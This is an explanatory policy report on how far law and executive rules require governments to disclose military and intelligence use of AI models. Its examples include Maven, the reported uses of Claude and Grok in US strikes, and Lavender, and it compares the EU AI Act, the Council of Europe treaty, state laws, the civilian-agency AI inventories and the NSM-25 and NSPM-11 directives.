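# Transparency and Usage-Disclosure Duties for State and Military Use of AI Models

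## What there is to disclose about military AI, and to whom

A usage-disclosure duty is a legal obligation to tell someone outside the unit running an AI model that the model is in use, for what purpose, how much, and with what results or failures. Lawmakers have begun to place such duties on technology companies and civilian agencies, but have mostly left out armed forces and intelligence services, which use AI on a large scale. Cameron Stanley is the chief digital and AI officer of the US Department of Defense, which the administration has called the Department of War since September 2025. In *Written Statement for the Record* (2026), he told a House subcommittee in May that over 1.2 million people used the department's general AI platform and more than 50,000 used its software for finding and striking targets.

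### Office chatbots, targeting software and autonomous weapons

An AI model is a program that developers build by training it on data instead of writing its rules by hand. A computer-vision model learns from images and usually does one narrow job, such as marking every truck in a drone video. A large language model learns from books, web pages and code, and can summarise a report, write software or answer questions in ordinary language. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a study for the Brennan Center for Justice, uses "foundation model" for a system that can do many general tasks like these. The most capable foundation models at any given time are called frontier models. A model's provider is the company that develops or supplies it, and its deployer is the body that uses it, here usually an armed force.

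Outsiders learn little from knowing only that an army has a contract for an AI model, because one model can do so many jobs. Most military users encounter AI as a chatbot for office work. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for this, offered Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok to 1.7 million users by September 2026, according to SecureWorld (2026). Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) quotes a source saying that people on unclassified networks would use such a tool to "make their PowerPoint slides a little bit more quickly and easier". Even on this platform, the line between office work and other military uses is not always clear. Stanley mentioned that some of its 60,000 automated assistants give guidance on the law of armed conflict.

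A decision-support system sits much closer to the use of force. It recommends or ranks options, such as targets, for a human who decides. The best-documented example is the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 by applying computer vision to drone footage. Google worked on the project but left after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir became the main contractor. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, describes how the software combines satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map. The installation at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision models scan the imagery and draw a yellow box around possible targets, and an analyst can confirm or reject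 each label. The user then picks a target, sees which aircraft or other weapons are nearby, compares them on time to strike, distance and fuel, orders the strike and watches the result, all in the same program. Language models, added later, answer analysts' plain-English questions about the data, suggest courses of action, and look for patterns across thousands of detections.

The gain in speed is large. According to CSIS, in exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 soldiers using Maven matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell with more than 2,000 staff. The system's accuracy is less clear. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reports that in early testing it identified tanks correctly 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell to 30 percent in snowfall. Those numbers are old and the software has surely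 improved, but Stanley's testimony contains no newer ones.

Unlike Maven, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks a target without a person approving that particular attack. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) mentions work on a US drone that picks and fires at targets at sea. Maven leaves the approval to a person, so a disclosure rule that covered only autonomous weapons would miss it. The scrutiny behind that approval can vary, and one officer described a rapid "Accept. Accept. Accept." when working through the algorithm's suggestions.

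### Six items and five recipients

A government that deploys military AI could disclose at least six different things about it, and could disclose any one of them while keeping the rest secret. "Transparency" is therefore too vague a word for what a government might have a duty to disclose. The examples below are invented.

| Item | Example for a targeting system |
|---|---|
| Model in use | A named language model runs inside the targeting software on a secret network |
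| Purpose | Analysts use it to summarise intelligence reports and to propose targets |
| Volume of use | 10,000 users, or 400 proposed targets a day |
| Test results | The share of vehicles it labels correctly, by day, at night and in snow |
| Waivers | A commander's permission to field it before it has passed a required test |
| Incidents | A strike on the wrong building after a false detection |

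The possible recipients also differ in what they can do with a disclosure. The centre of the executive (a president's or prime minister's office and the bodies that manage departments for it) can give orders. A legislature can change the law or withhold money, and some of its members can usually read classified papers. The public can vote and protest, but anything disclosed to the public also reaches foreign intelligence services. The provider can repair a faulty model and check whether the customer is keeping to the contract. Other states can adjust their forces and expectations.

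Pairing each of the six items with each of the five recipients gives thirty possible duties, and an argument against one often doesn't apply to another. For example, publishing a target detector's error rate might show an enemy how to hide its tanks, but telling a closed committee that the detector has a waiver would not. Each duty discussed below is one of these pairs, and the duties also differ in their timing and in whether anyone can check the disclosure.

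### How the American uses of 2026 became public

On 3 January 2026 US forces bombed several sites in Caracas and captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. The Wall Street Journal later reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the operation had used Anthropic's language model, Claude. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *The Cost of Conscience* (2026) dates the report to 13 February. In the Journal's text, as carried by To Vima (2026), the Department of Defense declined to comment and Anthropic would not say whether Claude had played any part. The military had got the model through Palantir. Anthropic, which was already arguing with the department over contract terms, afterwards raised concerns with Palantir about the use of Claude in the raid. It remained unclear what Claude did there, and the Journal noted that tools of this type can do anything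 from summarising documents to controlling drones.

The war with Iran, Operation Epic Fury, began on 28 February. Within a week, Central Command acknowledged that it was using AI to manage data for the campaign, as Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reported. In a video released on 11 March, its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, credited advanced AI tools with cutting some processes from hours or days to seconds. He added that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot. His forces had by then hit more than 5,500 targets. Cooper did not identify any of the tools, as DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026) pointed out.

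A much more specific official statement came from a lawsuit over air pollution. In April the civil-rights organisation NAACP sued xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, over 27 gas turbines in Mississippi that power the data centres behind Grok and that, the NAACP argued, lacked the necessary permits. The Justice Department sought to have the case dismissed in *The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026), filed on 15 June. It called Grok's availability a matter of "paramount national security" and attached a sworn declaration by Stanley, quoting him as saying that in the first days of the Iran war US forces had been able to deploy "over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours". The news agency AFP saw the brief the next day and reported on it in a story that Arab News ran as *Elon Musk’s AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran*.

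Measured against the six items, the declaration disclosed a surprising amount. It named the model, Grok, and listed its purposes inside Maven: targeting, intelligence, readiness and recruitment. It also gave a volume of nearly two billion tokens a day on the department's top-secret network, which Stanley converted to about 1.5 billion words. (A token is the unit of text that a language model processes, often a piece of a word.) But as C4ISRNET's *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (2026) observed, Stanley did not explain how military operators used Grok during combat.

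It is quite unclear how much Grok contributed to the 2,000 strikes. The Justice Department wrote in its memorandum that Grok, working through Maven, "enabled" them. But Stanley, as quoted in eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran*, gave that credit to Maven and praised Grok for "greatly increased operational efficiency". Central Command's own total for roughly the same days was also a little over 2,000 targets, so the number in the declaration looks like a count of nearly everything the US hit. It doesn't show how many of those strikes depended on a language model.

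Accounts also conflict over which model was used. CSIS wrote a few months into 2026 that Claude had supplied Maven's language features up to that point. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, said the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and could not easily switch on others. Both statements are hard to reconcile with Grok playing a large part in the first four days of the war. Perhaps both models ran side by side, since Toh and Ayoub report that the department had certified both for classified systems by March. More than three months after the strikes, a reader of the government's court filing still could not determine which model was used.

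Most of what the public knows about Maven's earlier history comes from *Project Maven* (Manson, 2026), a book by the Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson, published in March 2026 and based on hundreds of interviews. She had little official material to draw on. Kraus notes in his review that the programme has for years been exempt from reporters' freedom-of-information requests and that its budget is secret. Manson reported that the US used Maven in the 2019 operation that killed Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State, a fact that took more than six years to become public. She also found that in an early deployment in Somalia more than half of the software's detections were wrong, and that on one record day an Army corps used Maven to pass 267 possible targets to Ukraine. Kraus finds the book even-handed but wonders whether her military sources sometimes gave her a curated picture.

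No reporting duty produced the leak, the commander's video, the lawyer's exhibit or the book. How information became public affected its content. Officials volunteered details about speed and volume, which reflect well on the programme, while the Somali error rate reached the public through a reporter. Stanley's testimony in May also favoured the programme, although he gave it to a congressional subcommittee. He credited Maven and a companion data platform with enabling strikes on "upwards of 13,000 targets". He described the time saved as "from days into seconds" on one page and "from weeks to hours" on the next, without defining either measure, and he reported no errors or waivers.

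The least has been disclosed about incidents. During the opening phase of the war, a strike hit an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab. Nobody has publicly attributed it to an AI error, and the latest reporting cited by Just Security blames commanders who bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence. By the summer, the Pentagon had still not publicly completed its investigation. In the Carnegie Endowment podcast *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, Bateman and Manson (2026) listed questions that were open in late March: which decisions the military is automating, how well AI performs in battle, and whether guardrails can prevent fatal errors. The later filings did not include answers.

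### Lavender, and the Israeli army's reply

Israel's war in Gaza had produced a similar argument two years earlier. On 3 April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 and Local Call published an investigation by Yuval Abraham into Lavender, which he described as an AI system that marked people as suspected militants for assassination. His sources were unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. According to the summary of their account in Fortune (2024), the system listed up to 37,000 people with an accuracy of about 90 percent. If both figures are right, some 3,700 people could have been listed wrongly. Early in the war, according to the passage reproduced in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists. One source said he and his colleagues were often a "rubber stamp" and spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure the person was a man.

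The Israeli army (IDF) responded in a statement to the Guardian that it strikes only military targets and follows the rules of proportionality and precaution. It denied using AI to identify militants (The Washington Times, 2024) and called Lavender "simply a database" (Opinio Juris, *Expedient or Reckless?*, 2024). However, its website had openly described another tool that uses AI to produce recommendations for a human analyst.

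The two sides disagree about whether an AI model was in use at all, the most basic fact a state could disclose. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) later examined four digital tools of the Israeli military and concluded that they rely on faulty data and inexact approximations. This supports the critics on the quality of the inputs but does not show how officers used the outputs. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, concedes that nobody can fully test the published claims unless the army opens its systems.

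### Reasons for disclosure

The most common argument for disclosure is that it allows democratic control. Toh and Ayoub write that the Pentagon often hides even basic facts from Congress and the public, including what types of system it is adopting and whether they work, and a legislature cannot sensibly fund or restrict what it does not know about.

A more practical reason for disclosure is to protect civilians. Just Security argues that when a strike goes wrong, opaque software and classified records make it harder to reconstruct the decision, and therefore harder to correct the fault or offer victims a remedy.

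Disclosure could also make relations between states more stable, because governments that cannot see how a rival uses AI may assume the worst and automate faster themselves. There is less evidence for this argument, but Kraus reports a US general's view that adversaries will force the choice, and a Chinese official's remark to Manson that it is very difficult to know an enemy's mind.

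## How AI transparency laws exclude armed forces and intelligence agencies

Suppose a company sells the same language model to three public bodies. A benefits office uses it to assess who qualifies for housing support, a border force uses it to flag doubtful asylum applications, and an army targeting cell uses it to summarise intelligence reports and propose targets. The Pentagon's use of Claude and Grok makes this example realistic. If the model tends to confuse people with similar names, it will probably do so in all three places. But transparency laws tend to cover the benefits office fully, the border force partly and the targeting cell hardly at all.

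### What the EU AI Act excludes

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sorts AI systems by risk and puts the heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses, which include assessing benefit claims and asylum applications. Article 2(3), reproduced with its explanatory recitals in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*, leaves member states' powers over national security untouched. It excludes an AI system from the Act "where and in so far" as someone markets it, puts it into service or uses it exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It also excludes systems that run outside the EU and send their output to military or security users inside it.

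The exclusion depends on what an AI system is used for, regardless of who uses it. A private contractor that runs target-recognition software for an army is therefore exempt from the Act, as is the army itself. By the same logic, the Act should apply to a defence ministry that uses AI to screen applicants for civilian clerical jobs. Recruitment is on the Act's high-risk list, and this use would be hard to describe as exclusively military. However, the Act does not settle such cases.

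Recital 24 covers systems that move between military and other users. (A recital is an introductory paragraph that guides the courts but is not binding by itself.) If an army lends its document-analysis software to the police or a relief operation, even temporarily, the software comes under the Act, and the borrower must ensure that it complies. If an army adopts a product made for civilian offices, that military use stays outside the Act, whether or not the army modifies the product. A company that sells one system for both military and civilian purposes must comply with the Act, but the Act does not apply to its military customers' use of the system.

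So the exclusion depends on how a system is used, not on the software itself. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives*, an official guide for the public, suggests a narrower exclusion by describing exempt systems as those "exclusively designed" for military, defence or national security purposes. Hardly anyone would describe a general chatbot that way, but under Recital 24 its original design makes no difference when a targeting cell uses it.

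The scope of the excluded purposes is also unclear. Article 3, as printed in the text from the Council of the EU, contains 68 definitions, but none of "military", "defence" or "national security". ECNL (2022), a European centre for non-profit law, identified the problem while the Act was still a draft. It found that the EU treaties apply "military" to means, advice, tasks, capabilities and expenditure. One treaty article refers to military implications "or" those in the area of defence, which suggests that the two are different. The final Act uses all three terms and leaves the governments that rely on them to work out what they cover.

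### What the provider of the model still owes

The military exclusion in Article 2(3) covers only AI systems. Under the Act, a system is the finished product that somebody uses, while a general-purpose AI model is a component that can go into many such products. The exemption for scientific research in Article 2(6), by contrast, covers "AI systems or AI models". Whether or not the legislators intended the difference, a company that sells its model both to the public and to armies cannot use the military exclusion to avoid its duties for the model.

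The European Commission's *Article 53* lists four such duties. The provider must keep technical documentation on how it trained, tested and evaluated the model, and give it on request to national authorities or the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. It must give companies that want to build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits. It must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. The Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists further duties for providers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk", including notifying the Commission, assessing and reducing risks, and reporting incidents. The duties have applied since August 2025.

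All of this still applies in the example of the targeting cell, but it discloses almost nothing about the cell, because the documentation describes the model and not its customers. An arms company building the model into a targeting system could presumably request information on the model's limits like any other business, so the army may learn more about the model through the Act than anyone else learns about the army's use of it.

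The EU's code of practice, which providers may follow to show that they comply, comes closest to requiring usage disclosure. It requires a provider's model report to describe "how the model has been used and is expected to be used" (quoted in Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*). A provider could mention defence customers there. But Charnock and colleagues, who examine how AI companies use their own models internally, find that the code does not specify what the description should contain even for internal use. The reports go to the regulator, not the public.

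A model that a company builds for a single army and offers to no one else is a harder case. Article 2(3) does not explicitly exempt models, but its opening clause on national security powers would give a government a strong argument against oversight by the AI Office.

### The non-public section of the EU database

For police and border forces, the legislators chose a rule between publication and exemption. The Act sets up an EU database of high-risk systems. Under Article 49(3), a public authority must register itself and its use of such a system before the use begins (European Commission, *Article 49*). The benefits office in the example would appear in the public part of the database.

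Article 49(4) of the EU AI Act puts entries on law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control in a secure section that the public cannot see. Some of these entries cover sensitive uses, such as polygraphs and similar tools, which come first under migration in SpringLex's (2024) copy of the annex of high-risk uses. Only the Commission and national supervisory authorities have access, and each national authority can see only its own country's part, according to Recital 131 as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya.

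The secret entry is also shorter. *Annex II*, from the civil-liberties group Statewatch, marks the fields that these bodies can leave blank. The border force still has to identify itself and link to the provider's entry, which gives the system's name, intended purpose, whether it is still on the market and the countries where it is available. Neither entry has to describe the data the system uses or how it works. The border force can also leave out the summary of its fundamental-rights assessment, which the benefits office must supply. This last omission is strange because only regulators can read the register, so the summary would already be kept from the public.

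Of the six items that a government could disclose about a system, the supervisor learns which system is in use and for what purpose. The register does not cover volume of use, waivers or incidents. Even so, European governments accepted a confidential register for agencies that handle informants, smuggling routes and terrorism cases, which weakens the argument that a body with secrets can only publish everything or report nothing. Nobody has yet shown that the register works, because the duties have hardly begun.

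The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* of 8 July 2026 delayed the rules for classifying the listed uses as high-risk until 2 December 2027. It did not delay the registration duty in Article 49, but an authority can hardly register a system as high-risk before the classification rules apply. Systems intended for public authorities that are already in service by then can have until August 2030 to comply. The Omnibus also amended other paragraphs of Article 2 but left the military exclusion unchanged.

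### The Council of Europe treaty

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. Parties' commitments include suitable transparency and oversight for AI that public authorities use. Article 3 treats national security and national defence in separate paragraphs. Parties need not apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security interests, on the understanding that those activities comply with international law, including human rights obligations, and respect democratic institutions and processes. National defence is outside the treaty's scope altogether, without any such conditions.

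Article 3(2) lets each party choose whether to apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security interests. Those activities must still be consistent with international law, including human rights law, and respect the state's democratic institutions, so an intelligence service remains under some legal standard even when its government chooses not to apply the treaty. According to the treaty's official explanatory report, the treaty still covers ordinary police work, as well as dual-use systems in so far as their purpose is unrelated to national security.

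Article 3(4) of the Council of Europe's AI treaty excludes matters relating to national defence. The drafters took this wording from the organisation's founding statute of 1949, which excludes defence from its work. The treaty therefore has no provision under which a government could report on its army's AI, although the laws of war still bind the army.

The treaty was not in force in mid-2026. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe, according to Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* shows only one, made on 15 May 2026 by the EU, which is not a member state. The database also lists the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel and Ukraine among the signatories, which numbered 21 after Albania signed on 15 June (Council of Europe, 2026).

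The treaty would add little for companies in the EU anyway. When the EU ratified the treaty, it declared that it would apply it to private actors through the AI Act, which has its own military exclusion.

### California and New York regulate developers

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, puts duties on companies that train frontier models and none on the people or agencies that use them. The law followed much of the advice in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor had requested. The report recommended that industry publish information about its systems and that a reporting system collect the harms that occur after release.

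A developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or substantially changes an old one. The report includes the model's intended uses and the general restrictions on its use. The largest developers must add a summary of how they assessed catastrophic risks and publish a general safety framework. They must also send the state's emergency office summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, every three months unless they agree on another schedule. Developers must report serious safety incidents to the same office, normally within 15 days.

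No clause exempts a model because the customer is a government. The company in the example would publish the same report whether it sold to the benefits office or to the army, and the report would not reveal that either was a customer. Three other provisions reduce what can be learned through the law about military use.

The definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government. A developer therefore does not have to assess the risk that the US military will lawfully kill many people with the model's help, and such a strike would not by itself count as a reportable incident. The exclusion is narrower than a general military exemption because it does not cover unlawful strikes or strikes by foreign armies.

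Developers may also redact their published documents to protect national security. They must tell readers what kind of information they removed and why, as far as the reason for the redaction allows, and keep the full version for five years.

Under the third provision, SB 53 does not apply to the extent that it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. If a Department of Defense contract forbade a developer to publish information that the law required, the developer would not have to publish it. The military obtained the Claude model reportedly used in the Venezuela raid through Palantir. A secrecy clause in Palantir's own contract with the government would not obviously qualify, because the contract must be with the developer.

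New York's RAISE Act, like California's law, regulates developers and puts no reporting duty on an army or an intelligence agency that uses their models. The main difference relevant here is that it gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would bring it closer to California's law, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

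In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and called for federal legislation to override them. The order did not change either statute, because a president cannot repeal a state law and pre-emption requires an act of Congress or a court ruling. In 2026 Charnock and colleagues still treated both laws as imposing reporting duties. Even a successful challenge would do little to reduce what the public knows about military AI, because neither law requires disclosures about it.

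### Inventories of civilian government AI

The laws above mostly regulate products and the companies that make them. The United States and the United Kingdom also require government bodies to publish lists or records of their own AI uses, which comes much closer to a usage-disclosure duty.

In the United States, the current rules are in memorandum M-25-21, which the Office of Management and Budget, the president's budget office, issued in April 2025. At least once a year, each federal agency must draw up a use-case inventory, a list of the ways it uses AI, send it to the budget office and publish a version. Agencies must also identify "high-impact" uses, in which AI is the main basis for decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety, and apply minimum safeguards to them, such as testing before use. If an agency waives a safeguard, it must report the waiver to the budget office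 and publish a summary. Military waivers, by contrast, are among the least-known aspects of the armed forces' use of AI.

The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies do not have to produce this inventory. The memorandum also leaves out AI in national security systems, the information systems that agencies use for intelligence, military command, weapons and similar functions. These systems have separate rules and inventories. The Department of Defense is exempt as an institution, so its exemption is wider in one respect than the European one. It covers AI assistants that help officers make slides as well as software that proposes targets.

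Border forces do not get the blanket exemption given to armed forces and intelligence agencies. The Department of Homeland Security lists uses by its border and immigration agencies in its public inventory, though it may withhold sensitive law-enforcement or security information. Readers can typically learn from an entry that a tool exists and what it is for, but much less about how well it performs.

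The British equivalent is the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template in which public bodies describe an algorithmic tool, their reasons for using it, the data behind it and the human role in the decision. In 2024 the government made it compulsory for central departments when a tool deals directly with the public or significantly influences decisions that affect the public. The exemptions broadly follow freedom-of-information law, which lets departments withhold information for reasons such as national security, defence or the prevention of crime. They apply to the information a record would reveal, so a department can often publish a record with some fields missing, though a tool for choosing military targets would probably not appear at all.

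### The three deployments compared

The table covers the earlier example of a single model with three users, assuming that every rule has taken effect, that the benefits office and border force belong to the central government, and that the provider also sells the model on the open market.

| Law or policy | Benefits office | Border force | Army targeting cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: provider's duties for the model | Apply | Apply | Apply, but disclose nothing about the army's use |
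| EU AI Act: registration of the use | Public entry with a summary of the rights assessment | Shorter entry that only regulators see | None |
| Council of Europe treaty | Covered | Covered, unless the state invokes national security | Outside the treaty |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Developer's general report on the model | The same report | The same report, perhaps with redactions |
| US use-case inventory | Public entry | Public entry without sensitive details | None |
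| UK recording standard | Public record | Public record, unless an exemption applies | No record likely |

The duties in the right-hand column all fall on the provider. None of these rules requires the army to tell anyone outside the executive what it uses the model for or how much it uses it, or to report a waiver or a failed detection.

This also matters for the other two users. If the targeting cell is the first to notice that the model confuses people with similar names, no rule in the table requires the army to warn the benefits office, the border force or the company. The provider must report serious incidents that it knows of, but it cannot report a fault that a customer has not disclosed. If the benefits office found the fault first, outsiders might learn of it through the office's complaints procedure and its public entry.

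Transparency duties can depend on the purpose a government gives for using an AI model. All of these laws apply in some form to a border force that uses a model to sort asylum claims. If the same officers use it to check the same names against a list of suspected foreign agents, their government can say that the purpose is now national security, and most of the duties no longer apply.

### Legal reasons for the exclusions, and the critics' reply

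In Recital 24 of the AI Act, EU legislators based the exclusion partly on Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, under which national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state. They added that military matters are subject to public international law, which they considered the more suitable framework for AI in the use of lethal force. For intelligence work, they also cited existing national rules and "operational needs".

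International law is a weak substitute for transparency rules. The laws of war restrict what an army may attack and how, but they do not generally require it to publish which software helped it choose targets. The argument that national security is each member state's responsibility is stronger, but it only explains why the EU should not impose a transparency duty. The EU AI Act does not prevent member states from passing their own laws on reporting military AI.

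American states such as California are in a comparable position, because the US constitution prevents them from regulating the federal government's own operations, including the Pentagon's. No such limit required the exemptions in the federal inventory and the British standard, since each national government was writing rules for its own departments. Those exemptions are policy choices that the same governments could narrow.

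Critics of the AI Act generally object to how far its exclusion extends beyond member states' armies, rather than arguing that the EU should supervise those armies. *The AI Act National Security Exception*, from the University of Amsterdam's Institute for Information Law (IViR), argues that the exclusion contradicts earlier EU case law. In a 2020 case brought by the campaign group Privacy International, the EU's Court of Justice held that EU law applied to a British law requiring telecoms companies to give data to the intelligence services, because the duty fell on private companies. A national security purpose was not enough to exempt the British law. The AI Act, however, exempts such purposes "regardless of the type of entity", including companies. According to the full argument, published on Verfassungsblog, the clause took this form in the final stage of the negotiations, and a future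 ruling could bring the Act back into line with the earlier cases.

The critics seem right that Article 4(2) does not require such a wide exclusion. The EU already has a directive on defence procurement and a regulation on the export of dual-use goods, so it can make rules for companies that sell to armed forces. It could have required companies to document the systems they sell to defence ministries without dictating how the ministries use them. It is much less certain that the court would strike down or narrow a clause that the member states negotiated so deliberately.

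A second complaint is that national security is hard to separate from public security. The Act's definition of law enforcement includes protecting the public against threats to "public security", so the Act covers a police unit working on terrorism but not an intelligence service watching the same suspects, even if both use the same model on the same data. Verfassungsblog argues that this difficulty might limit the exclusion, since an agency cannot always show that its purpose was purely national security. The difficulty could as easily widen the exclusion, because the agency usually makes the first classification itself, and nobody has a reason to challenge it if the system is missing from every register.

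Statewatch's *Cop out security exemptions in the Artificial Intelligence Act* argues that AI may give a "veneer of technical objectivity" to discriminatory practices by police and immigration agencies, which the Act does cover. If so, the non-public section of the database is a poor remedy, because the people the system affects are best placed to notice the discrimination but cannot read the entries.

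The argument that the exclusions are too wide is strongest where a dual-use model does the same job for the military as for a civilian agency. A chatbot that drafts letters for an army's pension office has the same faults as one in a civilian benefits office and affects people in much the same way, but the American inventory rule excludes it because the army runs it. The European test, which is based on purpose, handles that case better, at least as written, but it still excludes AI used in a targeting cell, where a mistake would do the most harm.

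## Inventories and reports kept inside the executive branch

The US Department of Defense does not have to publish a list of its AI uses, but its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) keeps an internal one. CDAO's *Statement on DoD’s Compliance with M-24-10 and Transparency of AI Use* (2024) cited the department's legal exemption and described an internal inventory, then still an "initial list", that would follow the requirements for other agencies.

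Internal reporting is the weakest form of usage disclosure. A unit tells its department which AI models it is using, and the department may have to tell the president's or prime minister's staff. Nobody outside the executive branch sees the report, which avoids most concerns about exposing secrets. Internal reports still matter because a department that has lost track of its own models can't accurately tell a legislature or an ally what it is using.

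### The Framework of October 2024

President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), of 24 October 2024, ordered this kind of reporting across the US military and intelligence agencies. A companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), set out the details and applied wherever an agency used AI as part of a national security system.

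Each agency had to review its AI uses and decide which were "high-impact". A use generally qualified if the AI's output served as a principal basis for a decision that could create or worsen significant risks to national security, human rights, privacy or safety, among other things. The Framework also listed activities presumed to be high-impact if AI controlled or significantly influenced the outcome. These included tracking people in real time by biometrics alone for military or police action, classifying someone as a suspected terrorist in a way that could affect their safety or liberty, and producing finished intelligence analysis solely with AI.

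The list did not name target selection. A system like Lavender, which reportedly marked individuals as militants, would have fallen under the entry on suspected terrorists. A system that marks vehicles and buildings, as much of Maven does, would have been covered only if it met the general test, and its operators could have argued that the analyst's judgement was the principal basis for a strike. That argument is weak if the analyst accepts suggestions within seconds, but the agency using the system would have decided whether it met the test. The Framework left autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to a separate Pentagon directive. It also banned using AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike unless the agency had tested the system rigorously and trained staff oversaw the estimates.

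Agencies had 180 days to begin applying minimum practices to high-impact uses. Before using a system, they had to write down its purpose, benefits, risks and possible failures, and test it in realistic conditions. Where practicable, a reviewer who had not helped develop the system had to evaluate it. Agencies also had to train operators in the system's limits and the danger of relying on it too much, and continue monitoring it after deployment. If the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks, the agency was not supposed to use the system.

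Each agency had to send the president's national security adviser an annual inventory of its high-impact AI uses. Each entry had to describe the use, its purpose, its expected benefits and risks, and what the agency was doing about those risks. Agencies did not have to name the model, say how much they used it, or include test results. The Framework only suggested that oversight officials document incidents and report misuse to agency leaders and, "as appropriate", to the adviser.

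The rules on waivers were much stricter. An agency's chief AI officer could waive a minimum practice for a particular system for up to a year, and renew the waiver, after finding in writing that compliance would increase certain risks, unacceptably impede critical operations or gravely damage national security. The officer could not delegate the decision and had to report each waiver, with the justification and evidence, to the head of the department and the national security adviser within three days. The agency's civil liberties officers had to include all waivers in the regular reports they make under a 2007 law; those reports also go to Congress. Once a year the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the intelligence agencies, had to publish the total number of waivers and how many were still active.

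The public would therefore have received a count of waivers without any description of them. Ten waivers might concern ten chatbots or ten targeting systems. Even a count of zero is hard to interpret, because it could mean that every system complied or that nobody had yet found the ones that did not. In its statement, the CDAO reported that the department had no waivers from the similar practices in M-24-10, the civilian rules of the time. But the office was still identifying the uses to which those practices might apply, and it did not expect to finish checking its approach until January.

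### How NSPM-11 replaced it

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a directive on AI in national security. It rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which includes the Framework. This removed the legal basis for the annual inventory, the three-day notice of waivers and the published count.

Section 3(c) of NSPM-11 calls for a replacement. The Office of Management and Budget and the Committee on National Security Systems had 90 days to issue a policy on AI in national security systems with "implementation and reporting requirements". The committee sets security rules for these systems, and its members have traditionally come from the agencies that run them. *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Trump also signed a directive that month to re-establish the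 committee.

Agencies will have to report something, but section 3(c) leaves open what they must report, to whom and how often. The drafters must maximise consistency with the rules for civilian agencies, such as M-25-21, but only "to the extent appropriate". Full consistency could produce a stronger regime than the Framework, since civilian agencies must publish a version of their inventory and a summary of each waiver. However, the drafters are unlikely to find it appropriate for the Defense Intelligence Agency to publish an inventory.

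The 90 days ended on 3 September 2026, and the policy had not appeared publicly by early December. It may be late, or the government may have issued it without publishing it, which section 3(c) does not forbid. Section 3(d) also called for a classified annex by the same date "to address sensitive national security issues". That annex could contain some reporting duties, and outsiders would have no way of knowing.

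The most precise reporting duty in the public text of NSPM-11 concerns suppliers. The memorandum directs agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly act against its policies, but the head of an agency may grant exceptions of up to a year. The head must personally report each exception in writing to the president's national security and science advisers within 30 days. The public text no longer guarantees, however, that the White House will learn when an agency fields a targeting aid without the usual tests. NSPM-11 also defines "AI incident response", but no operative clause in the public text uses the term. It might be left over from an earlier draft, or the classified annex might use it.

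Two former officials assessed the change in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. Michael Horowitz, who worked on emerging capabilities at the Pentagon, finds more continuity than change, arguing that both administrations wanted human commanders to remain responsible for what AI does. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, approves of making commanders and agency heads accountable, but warns that a standard is only as good as the means to verify it. He wants Congress to write the main safeguards into law. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the US privacy group EPIC, is much more critical and objects that the new directive contains no equivalent of the old Framework.

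Horowitz makes a good case on the general principles, but EPIC is closer to right about reporting. A commander can be fully responsible for an AI system without having to disclose it to anyone outside the chain of command. The old reporting duties ended immediately, while their replacement depended on a policy the public has not seen.

### Duties that Congress wrote into law

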